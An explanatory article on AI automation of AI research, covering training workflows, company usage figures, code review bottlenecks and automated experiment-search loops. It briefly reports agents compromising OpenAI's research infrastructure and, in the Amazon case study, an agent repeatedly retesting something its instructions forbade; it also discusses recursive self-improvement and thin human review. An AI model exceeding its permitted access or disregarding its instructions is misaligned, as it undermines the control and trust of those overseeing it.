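# How language models speed up AI research, and what still limits them

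## How a frontier model is built, and where AI enters the work

AI research automation means using AI systems to do tasks in AI research and engineering, in part or in full. It has gone furthest at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These companies mostly use language models they trained themselves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where staff of these companies met academics, officials and forecasters. By then, researchers at the companies were already commonly using new models in their own work, often before the public could.

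### From an idea to a finished model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. Before a company trains a frontier model, its researchers spend a long time working out how best to do it.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different learning-rate schedule (a plan for how far each training step moves the weights) would let a model learn more from the same text. The researcher first trains two small models, one with the old schedule and one with the new, because a full-size training run ties up a huge number of chips for weeks or months. The researcher then compares the models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the new schedule gives a lower loss, the researcher repeats the comparison at several sizes and fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data or computing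 power. The fitted curve gives a first indication of whether the advantage will hold in a much larger model.

In practice, the process is less linear. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Owen used their accounts to describe the work as a loop: researchers form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyze the result, and start again. A bug or an odd result partway through starts a smaller loop of the same kind. One researcher guessed that a fairly complex training method takes about five rounds of debugging before it works.

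A large company then has to choose among many candidate improvements from different teams. Two changes that each help on their own may help less together or interfere with each other. The selected changes go into the recipe for the next large model.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and the training program adjusts the weights each time to make the prediction slightly better. Chips fail during pretraining and the loss can jump for no obvious reason, so engineers monitor the run throughout. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at doing tasks. The company then trains it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program that must then pass its tests, and is rewarded for success. Staff evaluate the model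 during and after training, using benchmarks (standard sets of problems with fixed scoring) and tests for unsafe behavior. If the results are bad, they may revise the data, the rewards or the original idea.

### Training compute, experiment compute and multipliers

All of this uses computing power, or compute. Training compute is the compute used to train a model. Experiment compute is the compute a company uses to test ideas, rather than to train the final model or serve users. Training, experiments and serving users compete for the same chips, and so do AI systems that do research. Three of Owen's eight interviewees thought compute might hold automation back even once the models were capable enough, because a company might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models.

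A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as multiplying computing power by a stated amount. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in the company's November 2026 video for investors, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain ability takes 100 units of compute to train, a 4x multiplier reduces that to 25. Alternatively, the company can still use 100 units and get a model that would have taken 400 before.

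Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far:

effective compute = training compute × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

If the company in Brown's example then found a 1.5x multiplier, its 100 physical units would count as 100 × 4 × 1.5 = 600. Brown told investors that multipliers stack in this way. That is a reasonable first approximation, but it holds only when the later improvement saves as much alongside the earlier one as it would alone, so two fixes for the same waste will not multiply. Brown also used the term more broadly, to mean the company's whole physical capacity times its multipliers.

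The multiplier also depends on what counts as "the same result". Toner and colleagues describe companies measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss. Loss is convenient because it is a single number that changes smoothly. But an advance in reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful without changing its pretraining loss, in which case it would get no multiplier under this measure.

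### Six phases of research work

To measure how much of the work AI does, we need a list of the tasks people do, which the stages of training don't provide. Economists who study automation usually get their lists from O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Its entry for computer and information research scientists is too broad to help much. The first task listed is analyzing problems to "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI engineer does.

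Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a finer breakdown of the work. Its three authors compiled more than sixty tasks from the literature and from brainstorming, and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that answers users reliable. The authors decided against sorting by stage of training because a task like writing code for experiments would appear under every stage. They split a task in two wherever they thought AI might automate its halves at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that require research judgment, which is skill at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to stop. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a new recipe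 for the later training stages.

Each task has a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful for looking something up or polishing a write-up, but the work is otherwise unchanged. At 2, it speeds up or improves parts of a task that a human mostly drives. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, while the human makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

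The authors call the ratings quite subjective, and Epoch AI published them as the authors' views, not its own. A bigger problem is that the list describes research as humans do it. The authors give the example that AI systems might not need to write a memo for colleagues. AI systems might also bring in tasks that nobody does now. The share of tasks with a high rating also doesn't translate directly into a share of progress, because writing the memo and picking the research direction count as one task each, however much each contributes.

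Owen's interviews are useful here as history. They date from 2024, when the tools in daily use were mostly coding assistants that suggested a few lines at a time, and they record what researchers then expected AI to take over first. Sorted roughly under the later six phases, Owen's summary of the answers looks like this:

| Phase | Tasks the researchers described | Prospects for automation, as of 2024 |
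|---|---|---|
| Decide | Research direction, ideas for improving a system | Harder |
| Design | Experiment plans, adapting ideas, setting priorities | Unclear; the researchers disagreed |
| Build | Writing code, creating a dataset, debugging | Easier |
| Build | Making an established system faster or larger | Unclear |
| Run | Monitoring training runs, fixing errors in them | Easier |
| Run | Allocating compute, organizing training across many machines | Unclear |
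| Analyze | Interpreting results, working out causes | Harder |
| Communicate | Informal collaboration, papers, documentation | Not assessed |

All eight researchers expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on hypotheses or analysis. They disagreed about how much that would matter. Two thought that within five years AI agents would write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. Based on how those two said they spent their time, this might cover half their work or more. Two others expected a modest effect, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected something in between.

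The researchers' reasons are more interesting than their dates. They spent most of their hours on engineering and debugging, while choosing a hypothesis took little dedicated time but determined whether the project was worth anything. Checking unreliable code can take up the time saved by having a model write it. Some of the work, such as keeping a large cluster running despite faults, hardly appears in published papers, so models had little of it to learn from. One researcher doubted that handing over even the coding would help with truly new research, because researchers discover which decisions they have to make by writing the code.

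Only eight people were interviewed, and only four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. Still, they seem to have got the order right and, apart from the two optimists, the speed wrong. Less than two years after the interviews, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described the company's Claude models as already matching or beating skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, with large gaps remaining in choosing goals. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a company has no obvious reason to invent gaps in something it sells, and these gaps are where the interviewees expected them.

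Evidence is also much easier to find for some phases than for others. Toner and colleagues divide the work into four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then ideation, then strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for the lowest level, a few for the next, and none for the top two. A realistic test of research strategy would need a way to score the answer, as well as a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep private.

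### Four degrees of automation

"AI is doing AI research" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people having different meanings in mind. The learning-rate schedule again illustrates them.

When an AI assists, the researcher directs every step and asks it for help along the way, such as explaining why a program crashed or writing a function that computes the new schedule. An AI that completes assigned tasks gets an instruction such as "train small models with these three schedules at four sizes and report the losses", and carries out the whole task. This requires a research agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write code, run experiments and act on the results. The researcher still chooses the question and decides how much the answer matters. Company figures on how much code AI writes cover these two kinds of use.

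An AI that runs a whole project might start with only the goal "make pretraining cheaper". It has to choose learning-rate schedules as a promising place to look, plan the experiments, become suspicious when a result is too good, and drop the idea if it leads nowhere. Epoch AI's scale doesn't fully measure this ability. Ratings of 1 to 3 correspond roughly to assistance, and 4 and 5 to assigned tasks. An AI could earn a 5 on every task in the list and still be bad at running projects, because the hard part is often noticing that an odd result in one phase has changed the question in another.

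Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop their successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. For example, the AI that found the better schedule would also build and train the next model, which would take over the search. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines than humans can, and that those machines could design even better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which human intelligence "would be left far behind", as quoted by Toner and colleagues.

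Whether the process has begun depends heavily on the definition, and is a separate question from whether it would run away like that. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern term to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing of the 2000s. In that writing, self-improvement counts as recursive only if it makes a system better at improving itself, not just better at some task, so a program that gets better at chess by playing against itself does not qualify.

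Most published work on "self-improving" AI does not qualify either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and separated bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard or the improvement procedure. Nearly all the papers were about the bounded kind. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) gives similar figures for a smaller set of 45 systems. Of these, 69 percent improved themselves against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and the improvement procedure was almost always a fixed program.

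Chen and colleagues also ask who approves each improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may select changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy, or nobody may check. This question is separate from the four degrees, since an AI can run a project from beginning to end while a human still decides whether its result goes into the next model. Most of the work they surveyed uses the second arrangement, but the survey could cover only published research, and the most advanced practice is inside companies that publish selectively.

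Those companies' own statements are consistent with this. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it was not inevitable. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that "closing the loop", the company's phrase for recursive self-improvement, was at the core of its business plan.

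## Writing code and keeping experiments running

Most of the numbers Anthropic and OpenAI publish about AI in their own research cover the build and run phases, two of Epoch AI's six. Engineers at these companies increasingly direct agents and check their work instead of writing code themselves.

### Handing work to an agent

The engineer first gives the agent a goal. For the learning-rate schedule, the goal might be to add the new schedule to the training code, make sure the old one still gives the same results, and train small models of four sizes with each. With access to the codebase and some chips, the agent finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Then it launches the training jobs, watches their logs and restarts any that crash.

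This can take hours, so the engineer usually starts other agents in the meantime, each with its own copy of the code so their edits don't conflict. One might speed up the loading of training data while another builds an evaluation. An agent can also start its own agents, called subagents, and give each a piece of the job.

When an agent finishes, it submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect line by line. Automated tests run on the change, and a reviewer reads it and asks for corrections. Once the reviewer approves, the engineer merges the change into the shared codebase, and other people's experiments start to depend on it.

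According to Anthropic, by June 2026 engineers could give Claude an underspecified problem and let it choose the method.

### A crash in tens of thousands of training jobs

Anthropic describes one such case, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Failures like this are hard to trace because a job depends on many settings, and an upgrade may cause a crash only in combination with one of them. While the incident was still going on, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster.

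Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. Environment settings are values a program reads when it starts, such as where to save files or how much to log. Testing them separately matters because if two settings change together and the crash stops, nobody knows which one was responsible. Claude traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag, which engineers normally use to get more information about a fault. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

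The problem suited an agent well. Each trial either crashed or didn't, so the result was clear, and the agent could run many trials, however repetitive the work. The task needed little research judgment because tens of thousands of jobs had already died, so the problem was clearly worth solving. Anthropic also chose this example itself, and METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI agents can do, warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research are biased toward successes.

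In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the company gained a cleanup it had been putting off rather than saving four years of anyone's time.

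Giving agents this much access also has risks. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning activity fell sharply while teams reorganized their work.

### Anthropic's figures

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production and identifies which came from Claude. It considers the result conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. Company leaders have given a higher figure, 90 percent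 or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of this code, so the 80 percent figure, though better documented, represents research less well than product work.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. (The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but its detailed account uses 2024.)

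Neither number measures whether the code works. To measure that, Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether each one succeeded. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent over the six months to May 2026.

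A rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss, and Anthropic also finds that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. The success rate itself is less certain than the rise. The judge is from the same model family as the agent and may miss the same mistakes. A session can also look successful if the engineer doesn't notice a mistake until the following week. The tasks change too, because people learn which problems are worth handing over and how to describe them.

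### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, median usage was above $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges outside customers, not from its own costs. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than humans worked.

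The company also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This is consistent with agents mainly writing code and running experiments, though planning would look small in any count of text because a decision such as canceling a project takes very few words.

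In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased. But available compute also grew significantly over the same period, and researchers with more chips will run more experiments whether they or an agent write the code.

A decline in requests for help at OpenAI may be better evidence that agents are useful. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those requests. Researchers with broken experiments have good reason to ask for help, so if they stop asking colleagues, they have probably found it elsewhere.

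OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI defined by how long a task would take a human. However, a human had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a short hint or a rescue from failure, and a simple count doesn't distinguish between them.

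In the same report, OpenAI says, based on its measurements, that it has met its goal of creating an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If most successes on tasks of a day or less needed a human to step in, the intern is probably not working alone for several days. Of the four degrees of automation, the intern fits the one where an AI completes assigned tasks. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less supervision.

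Usage kept rising after the summer. On November 18, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It puts median use in October at $2,400 a day and agent time at 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

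In October agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over this period, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the agents' success rate at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Writing serving code often involves making an established system faster, and Owen's interviewees had been unsure AI could take over that work.

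### Why code and agent hours overstate research output

More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, because agents can write longer code for the same task. An agent might write 400 lines where an experienced engineer would reuse a function and add 40. Agents also make it easy to build tools and clean up old problems that were never worth a week of an engineer's time. Some of this work is useful, but the 400th line of a logging tool contributes much less to the next model than a one-line fix to the training code. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate researchers' actual output from that figure, which requires assumptions about how coding combines with the rest of their work.

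Agent hours are an even worse measure of output. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures only running time, though Kahn described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, added up over all the agents and subagents running at once. Suppose three agents each spend eight hours on the same bug and only one finds a fix, which would have taken an engineer two hours. That counts as three agent-workdays but replaces only a quarter of a day of human work.

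In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since tried to measure the work more directly by estimating how much of its AI research and development AI leads, weighting each task by the human working time it takes. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a human only supervises. Claude produced some of the ratings. The 26 percent is still far below the 80 percent of code that Claude was already writing in May.

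### Code review becomes the bottleneck

Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewers used to keep up without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Engineers also learned how the whole system fitted together by reading each other's changes. But an agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

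Suppose a change takes five hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the total falls from six hours to one and a half. The writing is ten times faster, but the finished change arrives only four times faster, and review now takes up two thirds of the total time. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become such a bottleneck.

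*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year at Meta, the number of lines in a typical change rose by 106 percent and changes per developer by 51 percent. Together these imply about three times as much code to read per developer. A shrinking share of Meta's changes gets a review within 24 hours, and reviewers in some large groups face thousands of pending changes. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, but Meta's internal numbers also suggest that reviewers are struggling to keep up.

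The usual response is to automate review too. At Anthropic, Claude checks code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. When the company tested this on past changes, it found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That is a real gain, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the test covered only bugs that eventually caused an incident. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote that older code, whereas Claude now writes most of the new code and may be worse at spotting its own kinds of mistakes.

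*Codex Subagents & Claude 1M Context Fix Agent Workflows*, a secondhand summary, reports that Anthropic's code review product found problems in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, 7.5 on average, with under 1 percent false alarms. Within Anthropic, the share of changes that got a substantive review rose from 16 to 54 percent. If that's right, most changes weren't getting much careful human reading before, so automated review isn't simply replacing it.

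*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) explains that the team now aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that engineers undo after merging). Each change goes through automated checks and AI review, and its risk determines whether a human must also approve it (InfoQ, *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code*, 2026). Claude writes about 90 percent of this code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. People can lose track of their own work this way. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

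Counting incidents and reverts is a reasonable way to test product code, because users complain when the product breaks. Errors in research code can be much harder to notice. If an agent accidentally trains a model on slightly more text with the new learning-rate schedule than with the old one, both jobs finish, all the tests pass, and the new schedule appears to be better. Nobody reverts the code, and the error carries over into the scaling law fitted to the results.

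## Searching through many small experiments

An engineer who asks an agent to compare two learning-rate schedules can also let it decide what to compare next. The agent then needs only a score to optimize. It can change the training code, run it, check the score and try something else, hundreds of times if necessary.

### The search loop

The loop starts from a working training program and its score. Each round has five steps:

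1. **Propose.** The agent reads the best program so far and the record of earlier attempts, and chooses a change it expects to help.
2. **Run.** It edits the code and trains a small model on a fixed budget, such as five minutes on one GPU (the type of chip that trains most AI models).
3. **Measure.** A separate program, which the agent can't edit, scores the result.
4. **Keep or discard.** If the score beats the previous best, the new program replaces the old one. Otherwise the agent goes back.
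5. **Record.** The change, the score and any error message go into the record, and the next round begins.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized this loop in March 2026 with a project called autoresearch. Its training code was 630 lines of Python, according to Fortune (2026). Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by about 11 percent, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). Karpathy expects every frontier AI company to do the same with swarms of agents and then try the most promising ideas on larger models, where they may not work.

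Language models suit this kind of work because each run takes little compute and is scored automatically. Most attempts fail, but that matters much less when each takes ten minutes of chip time than it would if each took a researcher a day. Automatic scoring also replaces some research judgment, since the agent can test a doubtful idea instead of deciding whether it is worth testing. Automatic tuning programs have long done something similar, but they only choose values for settings that a person has listed in advance, while a language model can rewrite any part of the code and fix the errors that crash its runs.

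### One line of attempts or many

The basic loop keeps only one program, so it tends to keep building on whatever helped first. Suppose an agent has made twenty small adjustments to one model design. A different design might eventually do better, but it will probably score worse in its first comparison because the agent hasn't adjusted it yet, and the loop will discard it.

Other versions of the loop keep more than one program to work from. Beam search keeps the best few programs and tries changes to each. Tree search records how attempts branch, so the agent can return to an earlier branch. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. A language model "mutates" some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores the offspring (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A population can fill up with near-copies of one program.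 *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One divides the population into "islands". The other, MAP-Elites, balances a program's score against traits such as its length and complexity, so that different kinds of program survive.

Agents can also divide the work. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one part of the training recipe, such as the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) or the model's architecture. All the agents shared a record of what the others had tried. The team ran 1,197 trials on three small tasks, and only 45 of them beat the best earlier result. After launch, no human chose a trial or repaired a failed one.

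On the first task, which limits both training time and the size of the finished model, the agents cut the loss by 0.81 percent from a public record. On the second, they raised a small language model's benchmark score by 38.7 percent, and on the third they trained an image classifier 4.59 percent faster. The 38.7 percent gain depended on an inefficiency in the starting code, which used a form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to each other) that ran slowly on the team's GPUs. One agent replaced it, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. That was good engineering, but the 0.81 percent is a better guide to what the loop adds when people have already worked hard on the code.

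Ning and colleagues also compared ways of organizing the agents on the first task, giving each arrangement 200 trials. Ten specialists cut the loss by 0.73 percent, ten identical agents by 0.60 percent, and a single agent by 0.52 percent. Specialists without the shared record cut it by 0.33 percent. They could see the best code and its score, but not what had failed, and 61.5 percent of their trials ran over the evaluation time limit, compared with 19 percent for specialists with the record. Since each arrangement ran only once, the smaller differences could be luck. The effect of the record is more convincing because the frequent overruns without it help explain the gap between the two groups of specialists.

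*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more of these designs. It set nine targets for a small language model, such as using the fewest parameters (weights) or the least memory, while keeping its loss below a fixed limit. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes each on one GPU. The table ranks the search systems across all nine targets and gives the average number of experiments each one used.

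| System | How it searches | Rank with Claude Opus 5 (experiments used) | Rank with GPT-6 Astra (experiments used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Search | One program, one change at a time | 2 (88) | 2 (100) |
| Beam Search | Up to four programs, two changes to each | 5 (97) | 4 (96) |
| Arbor | Tree of hypotheses | 3 (54) | 3 (15) |
| GEAR | Evolving population | 4 (100) | 1 (100) |
| AutoScientists | Team of agents | 1 (85) | 5 (30) |
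| Heuresis | Archive of diverse programs | 6 (100) | 6 (87) |
| TPE | Automatic tuning of listed settings, no language model | 7 (100) | Not tested |

The simplest system came second with both language models. With only 100 experiments, a system that keeps several programs may have too few attempts to improve any of them. AutoScientists fell from first place to fifth with GPT-6 Astra, but it used only about a third of its experiments, so the ranking partly reflects how early each system stops. TPE came last, which supports letting a language model rewrite the code. TPE reduced the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the best search with a language model reached 13.2 million.

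### Large speedups on small targets

Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel (a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a chip) used in Gemini, its language model. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up the kernel by 23 percent and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

Amdahl's law explains the difference, since the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. For that to save 1 percent overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of training time (0.19 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01), so even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5 percent. Saving 1 percent of a frontier training run is still worthwhile, and Google DeepMind reports that the method cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated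 experiments.

Anthropic gives each new model a similar task. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster program must still pass the original tests for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

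Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs will not speed up by this much. It gives more weight to how models compare with each other and with a human on the same code. That comparison shows a very large improvement in a year. But speedups multiply, so three successive fourfold gains would give 64x, and reaching 52x does not take thirteen times as much work as reaching 4x. The human figure also covers at most eight hours of work, and Anthropic doesn't say how much faster the same person could make the code in a week.

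### The nanoGPT speedrun

Code that experts have optimized for years is a harder test. In the public nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

METR (2026) classified each record by how deep its idea was. The one clear breakthrough was Muon, a new optimizer that developers of much larger models later adopted. Deep ideas included a new attention mechanism. Moderate ideas, such as changing the amount of text the model processes per step in stages, took expertise to adapt. Shallow ideas could be as simple as upgrading a software library.

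Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a human, and METR rated all four shallow to moderate. In one, an agent called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR notes that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Public information also doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much guidance the human gave.

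Shallow ideas can add up to a large speedup. By METR's count, shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21x of the 31x speedup, and deeper changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. However, many of the early records applied techniques already invented elsewhere. An agent that only imports and adapts ideas could do well for a while, but it would depend on others to invent them.

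In July 2026, METR published its own test, in which six models worked alone, starting from record 78. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model use and GPU time over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. METR estimates the human cost of a 1 percent improvement at roughly $2,500, or 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the effort behind each record. At that rate, a person could have matched Opus 4.8 for about $3,750. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced a much larger speedup.

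METR summarizes such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent would make equal progress. For Opus 4.8 it was $3,300, so the agent is the better choice only on smaller budgets. The figure depends heavily on the estimated human cost. If people need only $1,000 per 1 percent, the horizon falls to $120.

Running the agent twice wouldn't necessarily double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. It clears them quickly, leaving little for a second robot of the same kind. A more capable model is like a robot that can reach higher, so progress from agents working alone would come in bursts as new models arrive.

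Newer models have done much better on another version of the speedrun. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a track that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. The models had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.5 only 8 percent. Prime Intellect continued only the most promising of several runs, which biases every model's score upward, but this can't explain such large differences between models.

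This is consistent with METR's result of 1 to 1.5 percent, because METR's agents started from code that had set the record only a few months earlier, while Prime Intellect's started well behind the human record, with many improvements left that people had already shown to be possible. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the best models differed from the rest mainly in testing those ideas more carefully. For example, they returned to ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another.

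### Getting stuck and wasting runs

Mistakes in the loop waste more time when each run takes hours instead of minutes. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using the loop on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part predicts which book a customer will buy next, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorts books into groups and subgroups, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. Across more than 220 experiments, the team recorded five kinds of failure.

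In 18 percent of the expensive experiments, the run failed for technical reasons, so the agent learned nothing about its idea. In one run of the cheaper system, the evaluator timed out on eleven experiments in a row before a person stepped in. The agents also repeated old mistakes. One agent was told in its instructions that 100 passes through the data caused overfitting (learning the training data too closely) and that it should not test this again. It tested this again at least six times, reasoning that the circumstances were now different. The agents also didn't consider how much computing time a run needed, and treated a 15-hour run on several GPUs much like a 30-minute one.

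For the expensive system, the team added a second agent to check and correct code before each run. In its first use, this agent fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left most of the GPUs idle for more than ten hours. For the cheaper system, undoing a bad change after the run was usually enough.

The agents also got stuck on one approach. One spent five experiments in a row on the same design, and the results didn't change by more than the noise. In a study by Ning and colleagues, a single agent spent 35 of its 200 trials on one cluster of ideas, and 32 of those trials crashed before training began. In an earlier speedrun experiment, Prime Intellect found that OpenAI's Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

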